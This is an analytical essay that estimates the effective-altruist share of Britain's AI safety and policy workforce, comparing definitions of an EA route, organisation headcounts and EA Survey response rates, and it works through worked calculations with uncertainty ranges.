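# Estimating the effective-altruist share of Britain's AI safety and policy workforce

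## Effective altruism, AI safety work in Britain and the share in question

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on their conclusions. It began largely in Oxford between about 2009 and 2011. Members give money to charities they judge unusually effective, and many choose their careers by the same test. For about a decade the movement has promoted careers in AI safety, meaning paid technical research or policy work intended to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Britain is one of the main places where people do this work, and no census records how many of them came to it through EA.

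### From bed nets to AI

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the movement's first organisation, Giving What We Can, in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The careers service 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical career, followed in 2011.

People in the movement compare causes on three points: how large the problem is, how far extra effort can solve it, and how few others are working on it. Cheap medical supplies for poor countries do well on these criteria. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, puts the cost of saving a child's life with measures such as bed nets at about $5,500.

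Effective altruists took up AI by the same reasoning. The leading companies aim to build systems that match or outdo people at every task. If they succeed before anyone has worked out how to make such systems keep to human values (the "alignment problem"), people could permanently lose control of them. That loss would affect every later generation, so it matters greatly to longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The problem also looks neglected. By the same introduction's count, a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, are making AI more powerful. Many people reject part of this argument and still work in AI safety, for example because they worry about AI-run cyberattacks next year. This is one reason it is hard to count the effective altruists in the field.

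Concern about risks from AI is older than effective altruism (EA). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA added people and money. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, and in March 2025 it said it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. One commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a 2023 post on an EA forum, wrote that "AI safety grew up inside EA", whereas global health and animal welfare existed before EA and do not depend on it.

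### Who does the work in Britain

Charities and other non-profits do both technical and policy work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, as an example of a non-profit working outside both industry and academia. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists policy, governance and advocacy organisations separately.

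In Britain, the field began in university centres. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, until 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute from 2018 to 2025. Cambridge still has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Google DeepMind, which has its own safety teams, is headquartered in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there.

The main government employer in AI safety is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science and technology department that tests advanced AI. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It therefore depends on their goodwill.

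Staff move between these employers. One researcher at the AI Security Institute reports having led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute, their first government job. Anyone who classifies people by employer therefore has to state whether the current employer or the first one is used.

### Why people ask for the share

Some people ask about the share because they worry about EA's influence. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the campaign group The Citizens published *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a complaint about the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AISI. The complaint argued that the taskforce included several adherents of EA, and that their views, along with the interests of large technology companies, explained why the summit focused on far-off catastrophe instead of present harms. The newspaper Byline Times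 covered the investigation in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023).

The complaint persists, but it now comes from opposite directions. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies. American officials attack it for getting in those companies' way. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War's slogan in September 2026 was "Americanism, not effective altruism".

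Scholars have made a milder version of the case. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, whose members now contribute to policy from many institutions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to identify a risk of monoculture.

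Narrow recruitment is a related worry. Transformer quotes an independent researcher, Alex Altair, who finds it much easier to take on people already in the network because strangers need vetting. This is sensible for a single employer but bad for the field as a whole. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which the movement was 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32, and a field that recruits mostly from it will tend to have similar demographics. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, report the criticism that AI safety's ties to EA made it ideologically uniform and shut outsiders out. They add that the field has since taken in broader perspectives, such as the study of whole systems in use. If so, an estimate from 2023 may already be too high.

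The share also matters for planning. Funders deciding whether to pay for another fellowship (a placement of several months that trains people for the field) want to know how many recruits come through fellowships, and so do employers. If most good candidates arrive through EA, recruitment depends on one channel and suffers when that channel or the movement's reputation changes. If few do, employers who advertise only through EA bodies miss most of the candidates.

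Critics of effective altruism and EA funders can both have a motive to want a high figure. Critics would see it as evidence of capture, and funders as evidence that their money worked. Government bodies have a motive to want a low one. It helps to know who produced an estimate, and for whom, before looking at the method.

### Five definitions of an EA route

An "EA route" into the workforce could mean at least five things.

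The identity definition counts anyone who calls themselves an effective altruist. Its main advantage is that one survey question settles it. But it describes where someone stands today, not how they entered the field, so it includes people who joined the movement after getting the job and excludes those who have since left the movement. The label also carries a stigma. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to EA causes, went bankrupt in November 2022, and the recent political attacks are unlikely to have made people keener to use the name. The label is also a poor guide to belief. Another reply in the 2023 forum discussion observes that many "EA" safety researchers do not accept cause neutrality, the principle of choosing problems solely by how much good one can do, and are just worried about a near-term threat. *Effective altruism in depth* instead treats anyone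 who applies the movement's principles as taking part, which would include people who have never heard of it.

Under the first-contact definition, a person counts if they first met AI safety through EA people or ideas. Ahmed and colleagues open with a hypothetical American computer science student who joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and picks a career to match. Critics usually have this path in mind. It is harder to decide which ideas count as EA. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. Those writings belong to the rationalist community, which is closely linked to EA but has its own forum, LessWrong. Ahmed and colleagues treat the two as one community, which suits a study of culture. For an estimate, it is safer to count people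 who came only through LessWrong separately and calculate the share with and without them.

The help definition counts people who received concrete help from an EA body, such as career advice, a job advert, a grant or a fellowship. 80,000 Hours, for example, offers advice, runs a job board and does headhunting. Organisations keep records of such help, so the definition is easy to apply, but it is just as easy to stretch, because it can treat reading one advert the same as living on a grant for a year. It also matters who helped whom, and when. The Citizens tied taskforce members to EA by grants they had received, by an advisory post at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder) and by freelance mentoring for 80,000 Hours. But someone who mentors for a careers service is giving help, and a grant to an established researcher comes after they entered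 the field. Such ties may well bear on influence, but they are weak evidence of how anyone got in.

The employer definition counts everyone whose employer was founded or is mainly funded by EA donors. Researchers can apply it without surveying staff, because large donors publish their grants. According to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, EA makes up a small part of global health work but dominates the AI safety ecosystem, and Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The definition includes an accountant who took the job because the office was near home, but misses every effective altruist in the civil service. It also needs a threshold for "mainly funded", and the obvious one is more than half of the employer's income in a stated year.

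Last, the counterfactual definition counts a person who would not be in the field without EA. This comes closest to what a funder is paying for, and no record contains it. It also has two readings. If the movement had never existed, many of the employers and fellowships would not exist either, and on that reading a researcher who has never met an effective altruist may count. The narrower reading leaves the field and its jobs as they are and takes away only the person's own contacts with EA. Only the narrower one tells one colleague from another, so it is the one to use. Even then the answer for each person is a probability, and the share is an average:

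share = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Here N is the number of people in the workforce and p₁ is the chance that the first of them would be doing something else without those contacts.

### One researcher, several answers

Ruth, an invented researcher, studied computer science in Leeds and first heard of AI safety in a lecture by a professor with no connection to EA. A friend sent her an advert from the 80,000 Hours job board for a three-month fellowship in London, funded by Coefficient Giving. After the fellowship she spent a year at a small research charity that got most of its money from the same funder, then moved to the AISI. She has been to one EA conference and liked the people, but does not call herself an effective altruist. Before the fellowship came up, she had an offer of a doctorate in machine-learning security. She thinks the doctorate would also have led her into the field, though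 more slowly, and that without the fellowship there is a one-in-three chance she would be doing something else.

The table shows whether Ruth counts under each definition, alongside totals for a group of twenty people at several employers. Ruth and the group are both invented.

| Definition | Does Ruth count? | Number counted, of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No | 4 (20%) |
| First contact | No | 9 (45%) |
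| Help | Yes | 12 (60%) |
| Employer | Not now; yes in her first job | 7 (35%) |
| Counterfactual | One third of a person | 5 (25%) |

A survey that asks the twenty whether they identify with EA will give a figure of 20%, while a check of the same twenty against fellowship and job-board records will give 60%. Both are correct, and more data would not reconcile them, because they measure different things. Nor can they simply be added, because the two groups may overlap. The four who identify with EA could all be among the twelve who had help, or none of them could be, so the number who meet at least one of the two tests is between 12 and 16.

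The choice of definition should depend on the purpose of the estimate. Identity matters most to someone worried that a shared outlook is steering policy, though a few people in senior posts can have more influence than any share would suggest. First contact is relevant to concerns about narrow recruitment. The employer definition shows how far jobs depend on a few donors. A funder considering another fellowship needs the counterfactual definition, even though its estimates are imprecise.

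### Top and bottom of the fraction

The share is the number of people in Britain's AI safety and policy workforce who took an EA route, under a stated definition, divided by the size of that workforce. The workforce is everyone in Britain whose main paid job is AI safety research or AI policy. An estimate cannot be checked unless it defines both numbers, but people usually argue about the first and neglect the second.

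The choice of denominator can change the share just as much. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, mostly in North America and Europe. By main area, 32 were technical, 25 worked on governance, 26 on how AI and society affect each other, and 10 on normative questions. If 20 of them had taken an EA route, all in the technical and governance groups, the EA share would be 35% of those two groups (20 of 57) but 22% of everyone surveyed (20 of 93).

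The numerator and denominator must also cover the same place and date and use the same unit. A former fellow who has moved to California belongs in neither. If the denominator is in full-time equivalents, where two half-time staff count as one, the numerator must be too. The Citizens profiled four people connected with the taskforce and tied two of them to EA, but this does not show that half the taskforce was EA, because the campaigners chose their cases for conflicts of interest and gave no total for the staff. Transformer's remark that EA dominates the field is about an ecosystem and its funding, so it cannot be used as an estimate of the share of people. Google DeepMind pays its safety researchers out of company revenue and the AISI pays its staff out of taxes, so a donor could supply most of the charitable money in the field and still fund a minority of the jobs.

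## Deciding who counts as the British workforce

### Place, field and role

A researcher who lives in London and works there for Anthropic, an American company, belongs in a count of British residents. A count of staff at British organisations would leave her out, but might include a researcher in California who works for London-based Google DeepMind. DeepMind's main team for severe risks hires in both countries. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (Shah, 2025) listed most roles in San Francisco, Mountain View or London, and *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) had separate application forms for America and Britain. Smaller organisations have the same problem. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, ran its fellowship in both London and Washington for the first time in 2025 and plans a larger presence in Washington, according to its *Annual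 Report 2025* (2026).

Residence is the better rule, because the question is about people in Britain and surveys ask people where they live. It is also harder to apply, because organisations often publish staff lists but seldom say which office each person works in.

The next choice is which work to include. A researcher who studies whether recruitment software discriminates against women works on AI policy, but not on severe harm from advanced AI. People disagree about where to draw the line between the two, and it moves. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) is by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the whole field for MATS, a research-training programme. The contractor found a group that collects cases of "AI psychosis", mental illness linked to conversations with chatbots, and admitted never having thought of this as AI safety work, having understood the term to mean primarily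 preventing human extinction. Effective altruists went into AI mostly because of catastrophic risk, so a broader definition of the field should lower their share.

The effect of including non-research roles is less predictable. Safety organisations tend to hire accountants and lawyers from the general market, but they usually want programme managers who already know the field, so counting accountants probably lowers the EA share while counting programme managers probably raises it. Advocates are another group to decide on, since most people would consider campaigning for a law to be policy work, but it is not research.

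It is safer to leave trainees on fellowships out of the workforce count until they find a job in the field. GovAI had 74 people on its three-month fellowship in 2025, which comes to 74 × 3/12 = 18.5 full-time equivalents over the year. The fellowship itself is help from a body with roots in effective altruism, so counting the fellows as workers would raise the effective-altruist share under the help definition before anyone knew whether they would find a job in the field.

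### People who do safety work part of the time

A university department where ten lecturers each spend 30% of their time on AI safety would add three full-time equivalents to the workforce. It would add ten people if any involvement counts, and none if safety has to be someone's main paid job.

Large companies raise the same difficulty. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that when they last reported, in 2024, one DeepMind team did much of the company's frontier safety work (testing new models for dangerous abilities and planning safeguards). By 2026, they say, a huge number of teams across Google shared that work. An engineer who spends six weeks a year on a filter against misuse is doing safety work, but few people would call it her job. Even the core team has no clear boundary. In 2024 its leaders thought any headcount between 30 and 50 was defensible.

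The MATS contractor found that a head count could be too high or too low. One man held senior posts at four organisations, having funded many of them and taken advisory or leadership roles. Adding up staff pages would count him four times. Contractors, however, tend to go uncounted, and the contractor noted that the map of the field left out the person who made it. Some websites had a mission statement and a contact form but no sign of any work. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers on several global problems, spends an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort on AI risk. A fifth of its staff could be counted as AI safety workers, though the contractor found this odd.

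Because the estimate is a share of people, the most workable rule is to count heads. A person is included only if more than half of their paid hours go on AI safety or AI policy, and is counted once, at the employer where they work most. Where a source gives only full-time equivalents (FTEs), one FTE can stand for one person. This is roughly right for a charity with full-time staff, but it can mislead for a university, where ten lecturers who each spend 30% of their hours on AI safety would count as three people although none of them meets the rule.

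### McAleese's worldwide count

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, is the fullest organisation-by-organisation headcount available. McAleese estimated about 600 FTEs worldwide in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

He searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool. For each one he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and what its people had produced, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Companies rarely publish a list of safety staff, so for them he worked mainly from research agendas and papers. He made some small errors, such as listing Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one place and 40 in the other, until a reader pointed it out. His corrected technical total is 604.

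Most readers thought the total was too low. One noticed that McAleese had raised his 2022 estimates for past years in the 2025 version. His estimate of technical researchers working in 2016, for example, rose from fewer than 50 to more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people who have been in the field for years, he must be missing similar people now, and thought the true total was 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

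That argument is weaker than it looks. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, as the reader supposed, but had also changed his model. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he gave each organisation its current size for every year since its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. Part of the upward revision comes from this assumption and is not evidence that people were missed. His old model forecast 484 for 2025, and he counted 604, or 25% more. Some of that gap is presumably real growth.

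There are better reasons to think the count is too low. McAleese estimated that Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had 10 FTEs, but a researcher there estimated 18. The researcher also objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and so missed academics who do the work without using the label, and McAleese agreed.

McAleese's counts for the companies also look low, though how low depends on what counts as safety work. Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, puts the total at about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with roughly 200 at OpenAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. McAleese counts 25 at OpenAI and 105 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and doesn't list xAI. Mentat points out that the column's tally has no stated definition of a safety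 role. If it includes staff who moderate harmful content, much of the difference comes from the definition.

The MATS contractor began a newer count in spring 2026 to estimate the headcount and annual spending of every organisation in the field, and expected MATS to publish a formal report later that year. Anyone making an estimate should look for that report first, since its figures would replace McAleese's.

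### Adding up the British rows

McAleese does not sort his organisations by country. The table lists and totals those based in Britain, with one row each for the AISI and DeepMind instead of his two. It omits Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

| Organisation | What it is | FTEs | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Government testing body (50 technical, 25 governance) | 75 | 75 |
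| GovAI | Think tank on AI governance | 40 | 115 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | University centre on AI and society | 25 | 140 |
| Apollo Research | Non-profit that tests models for deception | 19 | 159 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Research institute on data, AI and society | 15 | 174 |
| David Krueger's group | Cambridge research group | 15 | 189 |
| Conjecture | AI safety company | 10 | 199 |
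| London Initiative for AI Safety | Shared office and training programmes | 10 | 209 |
| ControlAI | Campaign group | 10 | 219 |
| Forethought | Research non-profit | 8 | 227 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Research non-profit | 5 | 232 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Policy think tank | 5 | 237 |
| Geodesic | Technical research group | 4 | 241 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | University centre | 3 | 244 |
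| Aligned AI | Start-up | 2 | 246 |
| Formation Research | Research group | 2 | 248 |
| ARIA | Government agency that funds research | 1 | 249 |
| Google DeepMind | Company (30 technical, 10 governance) | 40 | 289 |

The British total is 249 without DeepMind and 289 with it, or about a quarter of McAleese's world total. Several rows need correcting before the total is used to calculate the effective-altruist share.

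Krueger has moved from Cambridge to Montreal. Removing his group brings the totals down to 234 and 274.

McAleese's figure for GovAI is 40, but GovAI says that its research team grew from 11 to 17 during 2025. The two figures may describe different groups. GovAI also has staff who run its programmes and its office, and 17 researchers plus the 18.5 FTEs of fellows would come to 35.5, close to 40. McAleese does not say whether he included fellows. Both figures include some people in Washington.

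The Leverhulme Centre, counted at 25, is the clearest overcount. Someone who works there told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of its research concerns the risks of very advanced AI, and expected the same of other broad institutes such as Ada Lovelace. McAleese had already cut his 2022 figure for the centre to about 4 after a reader challenged it.

McAleese's estimate of 40 people at DeepMind includes some in America, and the company does not publish how many work in each country. The estimate may also be too low, because one reader of his post believed that the safety team alone had passed 40. The AISI employs more people than the 75 he gives for it.

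Other people are missing altogether. McAleese has a single row each for Anthropic's and OpenAI's technical staff, wherever they work, so their London researchers are not identified as working in Britain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university group, has no row. McAleese lists one FTE for ARIA, although ARIA spends its money mostly on outside teams. A scientist whose salary comes from an ARIA grant belongs in the workforce as much as one at a charity.

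McAleese's figures are therefore too high for the broad institutes and too low for companies, government and ordinary university departments. These errors affect the EA share as well as the total, because the people he missed work mostly in places where EA recruits and funds less.

### Three denominators

The narrow denominator covers researchers on severe risks at the organisations McAleese lists. Adding half of DeepMind's 40 to the 249, on the guess that half the team is in Britain, gives 269. Subtracting Krueger's 15, Ada Lovelace's 15, and the 19 of the Leverhulme Centre's 25 who don't work on advanced AI leaves 220. Using GovAI's own figure of 17 instead of 40 lowers the total to 197. Removing the London Initiative for AI Safety and ControlAI, whose work is mostly support and campaigning, leaves 177.

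The middle denominator covers everyone in Britain who works on severe risks from AI, including advocates and the support staff of safety organisations. Putting back ControlAI, the London Initiative and GovAI's other 23 people gives 220. Adding 50%, the bottom of the reader's range, for the people McAleese missed makes 330. The low end seems right because the reader's argument rests partly on the change of model, although the evidence from Berkeley and the companies would support a higher figure.

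The broad denominator covers everyone working on AI policy and ethics. Adding back the Ada Lovelace Institute's 15 people and the Leverhulme Centre's other 19 brings the count to 364. The remaining figures are guesses: 50 people in policy and ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; 200 in the AI policy teams of government departments and regulators; and 50 in university groups on AI law and ethics. They bring the total to 664.

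The fourth column of the table shows 100 divided by each denominator. The 100 is an invented number of people in the narrow group who entered with help from an EA body.

| Denominator | Who is in it | Size | Share, same 100 people | Share, numerator recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Researchers on severe risks, listed organisations | 177 | 56% | 56% (100) |
| Middle | All staff working on severe risks | 330 | 30% | 40% (131) |
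| Broad | All AI safety, policy and ethics | 664 | 15% | 22% (148) |

A critic could say that most of the field came in with EA help, and a civil servant could say that about one person in seven did, even if they agreed about every individual. But the two lower figures in that column are wrong, because they assume that nobody outside the narrow group took an EA route. The last column is instead based on the assumption that one in five of the 153 people added by the middle denominator had EA help, and one in twenty of the 334 added by the broad one. The shares still differ a good deal, but much less. Anyone who widens the denominator has to look for EA routes among the people this adds.

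All three workforce sizes are for September 2025. McAleese fitted annual growth of 21% to technical FTEs and about 30% to non-technical ones. At those rates the workforce would be a quarter to two-fifths larger by December 2026, so dividing a late-2026 count of EA entrants by the September 2025 sizes would overstate the share.

The middle denominator is the best default because it fits the work that EA bodies recruit for and does not depend on the guess of 300 people in the Turing Institute, government and the universities. A funder of research fellowships may prefer the narrow one. Someone asking how far EA shapes British AI policy needs the broad one, which includes the officials who draft the rules, and should try to replace the guess. Government departments publish organisation charts twice a year, and anyone can use a freedom of information request to ask how many people work on AI policy.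 Halving the 300 would raise the recounted broad share from 22% to 27%, and doubling it would lower the share to 17%.

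## Estimating from the survey of effective altruists

The research group Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey of people in the effective altruism movement every year or two and publishes results for Britain. Combining these results with a few other figures, some of them guesses, gives a rough estimate of the effective-altruist share of the AI workforce, which the survey doesn't measure directly.

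### Who answers

Rethink Priorities runs the survey online and invites anyone who identifies with EA or has any involvement in the movement, however slight. The 2024 survey opened that December and took about ten minutes. One randomly chosen respondent won $1,000 to give to charity. People can share the link with others. Of the respondents, 29.4% found the survey through an email sent to them directly, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many rationalist readers.

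The survey's respondents chose to take part, and a random sample is hardly practical because so few people are involved in EA. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 6,000 Americans for another purpose, it found around 150 who plausibly knew what EA was, and at most three who seemed to have any real involvement. There is also no membership list to compare the respondents with, so nobody knows how they differ from the effective altruists who didn't respond.

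In 2024, 2,078 people took part in the survey, 42% fewer than the 3,567 that Sleegers and Moss reported for 2022 in *EA Survey 2022: Demographics*. Either the movement shrank or a smaller share of it answered, and the two explanations would affect the estimate differently.

As of early December 2026, the 2024 survey still seems to be the latest with results. Rethink Priorities said in early 2025 that it planned the next full survey for 2026. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a digest from February 2026, presents the 2024 findings as recently released.

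### The British respondents

*EA Survey 2024: Geography* (Elsey and Moss) found that 13.5% of respondents, about 281 people, were in Britain, second only to the United States with 34.4%. London had 6.7%, about 139 people, more than any other city.

British respondents are unusually engaged with EA. Rethink Priorities asks people to rate their engagement on a five-point scale, from having merely heard of EA to being heavily involved, for example by working at an EA organisation. In Britain 41% chose the top level, compared with 24% in America. The figure was 72% in Oxford and 49% in London. Excluding Oxford narrows the gap with America but does not close it.

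Of the respondents living in Britain, 34.1% came originally from another country. Counting by residence includes them, but a count based on British student societies would miss many of them. Elsey and Moss also found that respondents in Britain gave AI risk a relatively higher priority than Americans did. That makes it a little more likely that effective altruists in Britain work on AI, although many people who rate a problem highly work on something else.

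### Two different shares

Survey data on effective altruists can show what share of them work on AI safety. This section estimates the share of AI safety workers who are effective altruists. The two shares have the same numerator, the number of effective altruists who work on AI safety, but different denominators.

Suppose Britain has 500 effective altruists and 90 of them work on AI safety. A perfect survey of the movement would show that 18% work on AI safety, however large the AI safety workforce is. Those 90 people would make up 90% of a workforce of 100, 33% of a workforce of 275, and 9% of a workforce of 1,000.

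To get from one share to the other, multiply by the number of effective altruists and divide by the number of AI safety workers:

share of AI workers who are EAs = (share of EAs who work on AI × number of EAs) ÷ number of AI workers

The number of effective altruists in Britain is itself unknown, but it equals the number of British respondents divided by the response rate. The whole calculation is then:

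respondents × British share × share working on AI safety ÷ response rate ÷ workforce

The first two inputs are 2,078 and 13.5%. The other three need more work.

### How many effective altruists work on AI

The only published figure of this kind is from 2019, when the survey asked which problems people were working on. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) reports that AI came first among people at the top level of engagement, with 18%, followed by movement building with 15%, while global poverty had 6%. Respondents could tick several problems, and 80,000 Hours scaled the answers to add up to 100%, so someone who ticked AI and two other areas adds less to the AI figure than someone who ticked only AI, which suits a workforce defined by people's main job.

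Rethink Priorities left the question out in 2020, and the list of posts planned for its *EA Survey 2024* includes none on the problems people work on. Any figure for 2024 is therefore an assumption.

It would be a mistake to apply the 18% to all 281 British respondents, because it describes the most engaged. 80,000 Hours checked the second-highest level and found much the same pattern there. In 2022 the top two levels made up 65% of respondents in Britain. The remaining 35% are much less likely to have a job of this kind: in 2024, 42.4% of highly engaged respondents worldwide, but only 11.7% of the others, gave working full time on an important problem as their main way of doing good. Reducing 18% in the same proportion gives 5% for the less engaged. The British average is then

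0.65 × 18% + 0.35 × 5% ≈ 13%

The same figures imply that about 32% of British respondents work full time on some important problem. If 13% of British respondents work full time on AI, they make up about two-fifths of that group, which seems reasonable. The true share could well be higher, since AI has risen in the movement's priorities since 2019. But at 25%, nearly four in five of the group would work on AI, so a share much above that is hard to justify.

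The estimate should be based on the share of respondents who work on AI safety or policy. The share who call AI risk a top priority, 35% in 2024, includes people who work on other things. Using it with the other inputs below would make effective altruists 89% of Britain's AI safety and policy workforce.

### What fraction of effective altruists respond

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* estimated its response rate by comparing the number of respondents from particular groups with outside counts of those groups. Respondents included 613 members of the movement's main online forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts (40%), and 907 members of local groups, whose organisers reported 2,124 regular attendees (43%). In a chat group shared by the staff of three EA organisations, 11 of the 28 people who replied to a poll had taken the survey (39%). Rethink Priorities set aside a much lower figure,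 19% of those who had signed Giving What We Can's donation pledge, because many people sign the pledge and have no other contact with the movement.

It estimated a 40% response rate for the top two levels of engagement. There were 926 such respondents, which implies about 926 ÷ 0.40 = 2,315 highly engaged members worldwide. For the middle level, it could only guess at a response rate between 10% and 30%. Its overall estimate was 6,500 active members, with a 90% range of 4,700 to 10,000. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) applied the same method to the 2020 survey and got about 7,400 active members, 14% more, but allowed a reasonable chance that there had been no growth.

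The 40% may be too high even for 2019. People who reply to a poll in a chat group probably also fill in surveys. Some forum users belong to local groups, so the comparisons overlap.

80,000 Hours multiplied the 18% by roughly 2,350 people and concluded that about 430 of the most engaged effective altruists worked on AI. According to a later correction, a total of this size covers the top two levels of engagement together, but the table still has the old label. Rethink Priorities put the top level alone at 1,140 people, which at 18% gives about 205 working on AI.

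The 2024 survey has no published response rate, but one can be estimated from earlier surveys. The 2018 and 2019 surveys had 2,500 to 2,600 respondents each. If the movement was the same size in 2024 as in 2019, the 2024 survey's 2,078 respondents imply a response rate of about 33%. A rate of 40% would mean the movement had shrunk by about a fifth, which is possible. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences, had seen two years of falling engagement before it grew by 20 to 25% in 2025.

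The other check uses people who gave an email address or logged in, which let the survey team match their answers across years. Of about 3,200 such people in 2022, only around 730 (23%) were matched to a response in 2024. If all 3,200 were still effective altruists in 2024, the response rate was roughly 23%. If half had left, it was roughly 46%. A few people may have used a different address in 2024, which would raise both figures slightly. A response rate of 25 to 50% therefore covers most plausible cases.

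### The estimate

The middle denominator of 330 people is for September 2025, nine months after the survey opened. Removing nine months' growth of about 20% gives 330 ÷ 1.2 = 275 people in December 2024.

With 40% as the response rate, the estimate is:

2,078 × 0.135 × 0.13 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 91 people

91 ÷ 275 ≈ 33%

So about a third of the people in Britain whose main job concerns severe AI risks would be effective altruists, in the loose sense of being people the survey is meant for.

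The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The range for Britain's share is the ordinary sampling error for 2,078 answers. The low end of the workforce range makes no allowance for people missing from the headcount, and the high end doubles the headcount to include them. Both ends are adjusted back to December 2024.

| Input | Central value | Value that lowers the share | Value that raises the share |
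|---|---|---|---|
| British share of the movement | 13.5% | 12% (result 29%) | 15% (result 37%) |
| Share working on AI safety | 13% | 8% (result 20%) | 25% (result 64%) |
| Response rate | 40% | 50% (result 27%) | 25% (result 53%) |
| Workforce, December 2024 | 275 | 370 (result 25%) | 185 (result 49%) |
| All four together | result 33% | result 11% | result 168% |

The last figure is impossible because it would require 312 effective altruists in a workforce of 185, so the high values cannot all be true.

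The four inputs are also unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in each input can be expressed as a factor, the square root of the ratio of the range's top to its bottom. The factors are 1.12 for the British share, 1.77 for the share working on AI, and 1.41 each for the response rate and the workforce. Taking the logarithm of each factor, adding the squares of the logarithms, taking the square root and converting back gives a combined factor of about 2.1. Dividing and multiplying 33% by that factor gives a range of roughly 15% to 70%.

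Most of that width comes from the share working on AI. If a future survey had a question about people's main paid job, that factor would shrink to about 1.2, and the combined range would narrow to about 20–55%. A higher response rate would narrow the range less.

We can check the result without a response rate for 2024 by starting from the 430 people worldwide at the top two levels who worked on AI in 2019. In 2022 Britain had about 16% of the respondents at those levels, so its share of the 430 would be about 69 people, or 25% of the 275. This is probably too low, because the number of effective altruists working on AI has presumably grown since 2019, but it is close enough to 33% to be reassuring. The check is not independent, though, because it relies on the same 18% and on the 2019 response rate.

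### Errors in who answers

Highly engaged people answer the survey more often, but the calculation applies one response rate to everyone. Less engaged people like Ruth, the invented researcher, are free to take the survey but may never see the link. The calculation implies about 36 British respondents who work on AI safety, of whom 5 or so would be less engaged. At a 40% response rate, those 5 represent 12 or 13 people, and the estimate is 33%. At 10%, the low end of Rethink Priorities' guess for the middle level of engagement, they represent 50 people, and the estimate rises to 46%. At 30%, it is about 35%. The estimate is thus quite sensitive to a handful of less engaged respondents.

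It's debatable whether middle-level respondents should count as effective altruists. Among this group in 2019, Rethink Priorities found that about 80% had made a donation influenced by EA, but just under 40% had changed their career plans because of it.

Some senior people avoid the survey. Rethink Priorities had heard from prominent figures who feared being identified from their answers, although it thought the risk was slight. The British field is small enough that the same worry could put off people in London, especially those in government, which would make the estimate too low.

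Local organisers can distort the figures for a place by urging their members to take the survey, so Elsey and Moss warn against reading changes in a city's share as growth or decline. If an organiser in Oxford had persuaded 30 more people to answer, Britain's share would have risen from 13.5% to 14.8%, and the estimate from 33% to about 37%, without anyone changing jobs. The effect is probably smaller in Britain than in most countries, because only 25.8% of British respondents belong to a local group, compared with 40 to 80% in many countries. But British respondents are highly engaged, which suggests that they answer more readily than others. If so, Britain has less than 13.5% of the movement and the estimate is too high.

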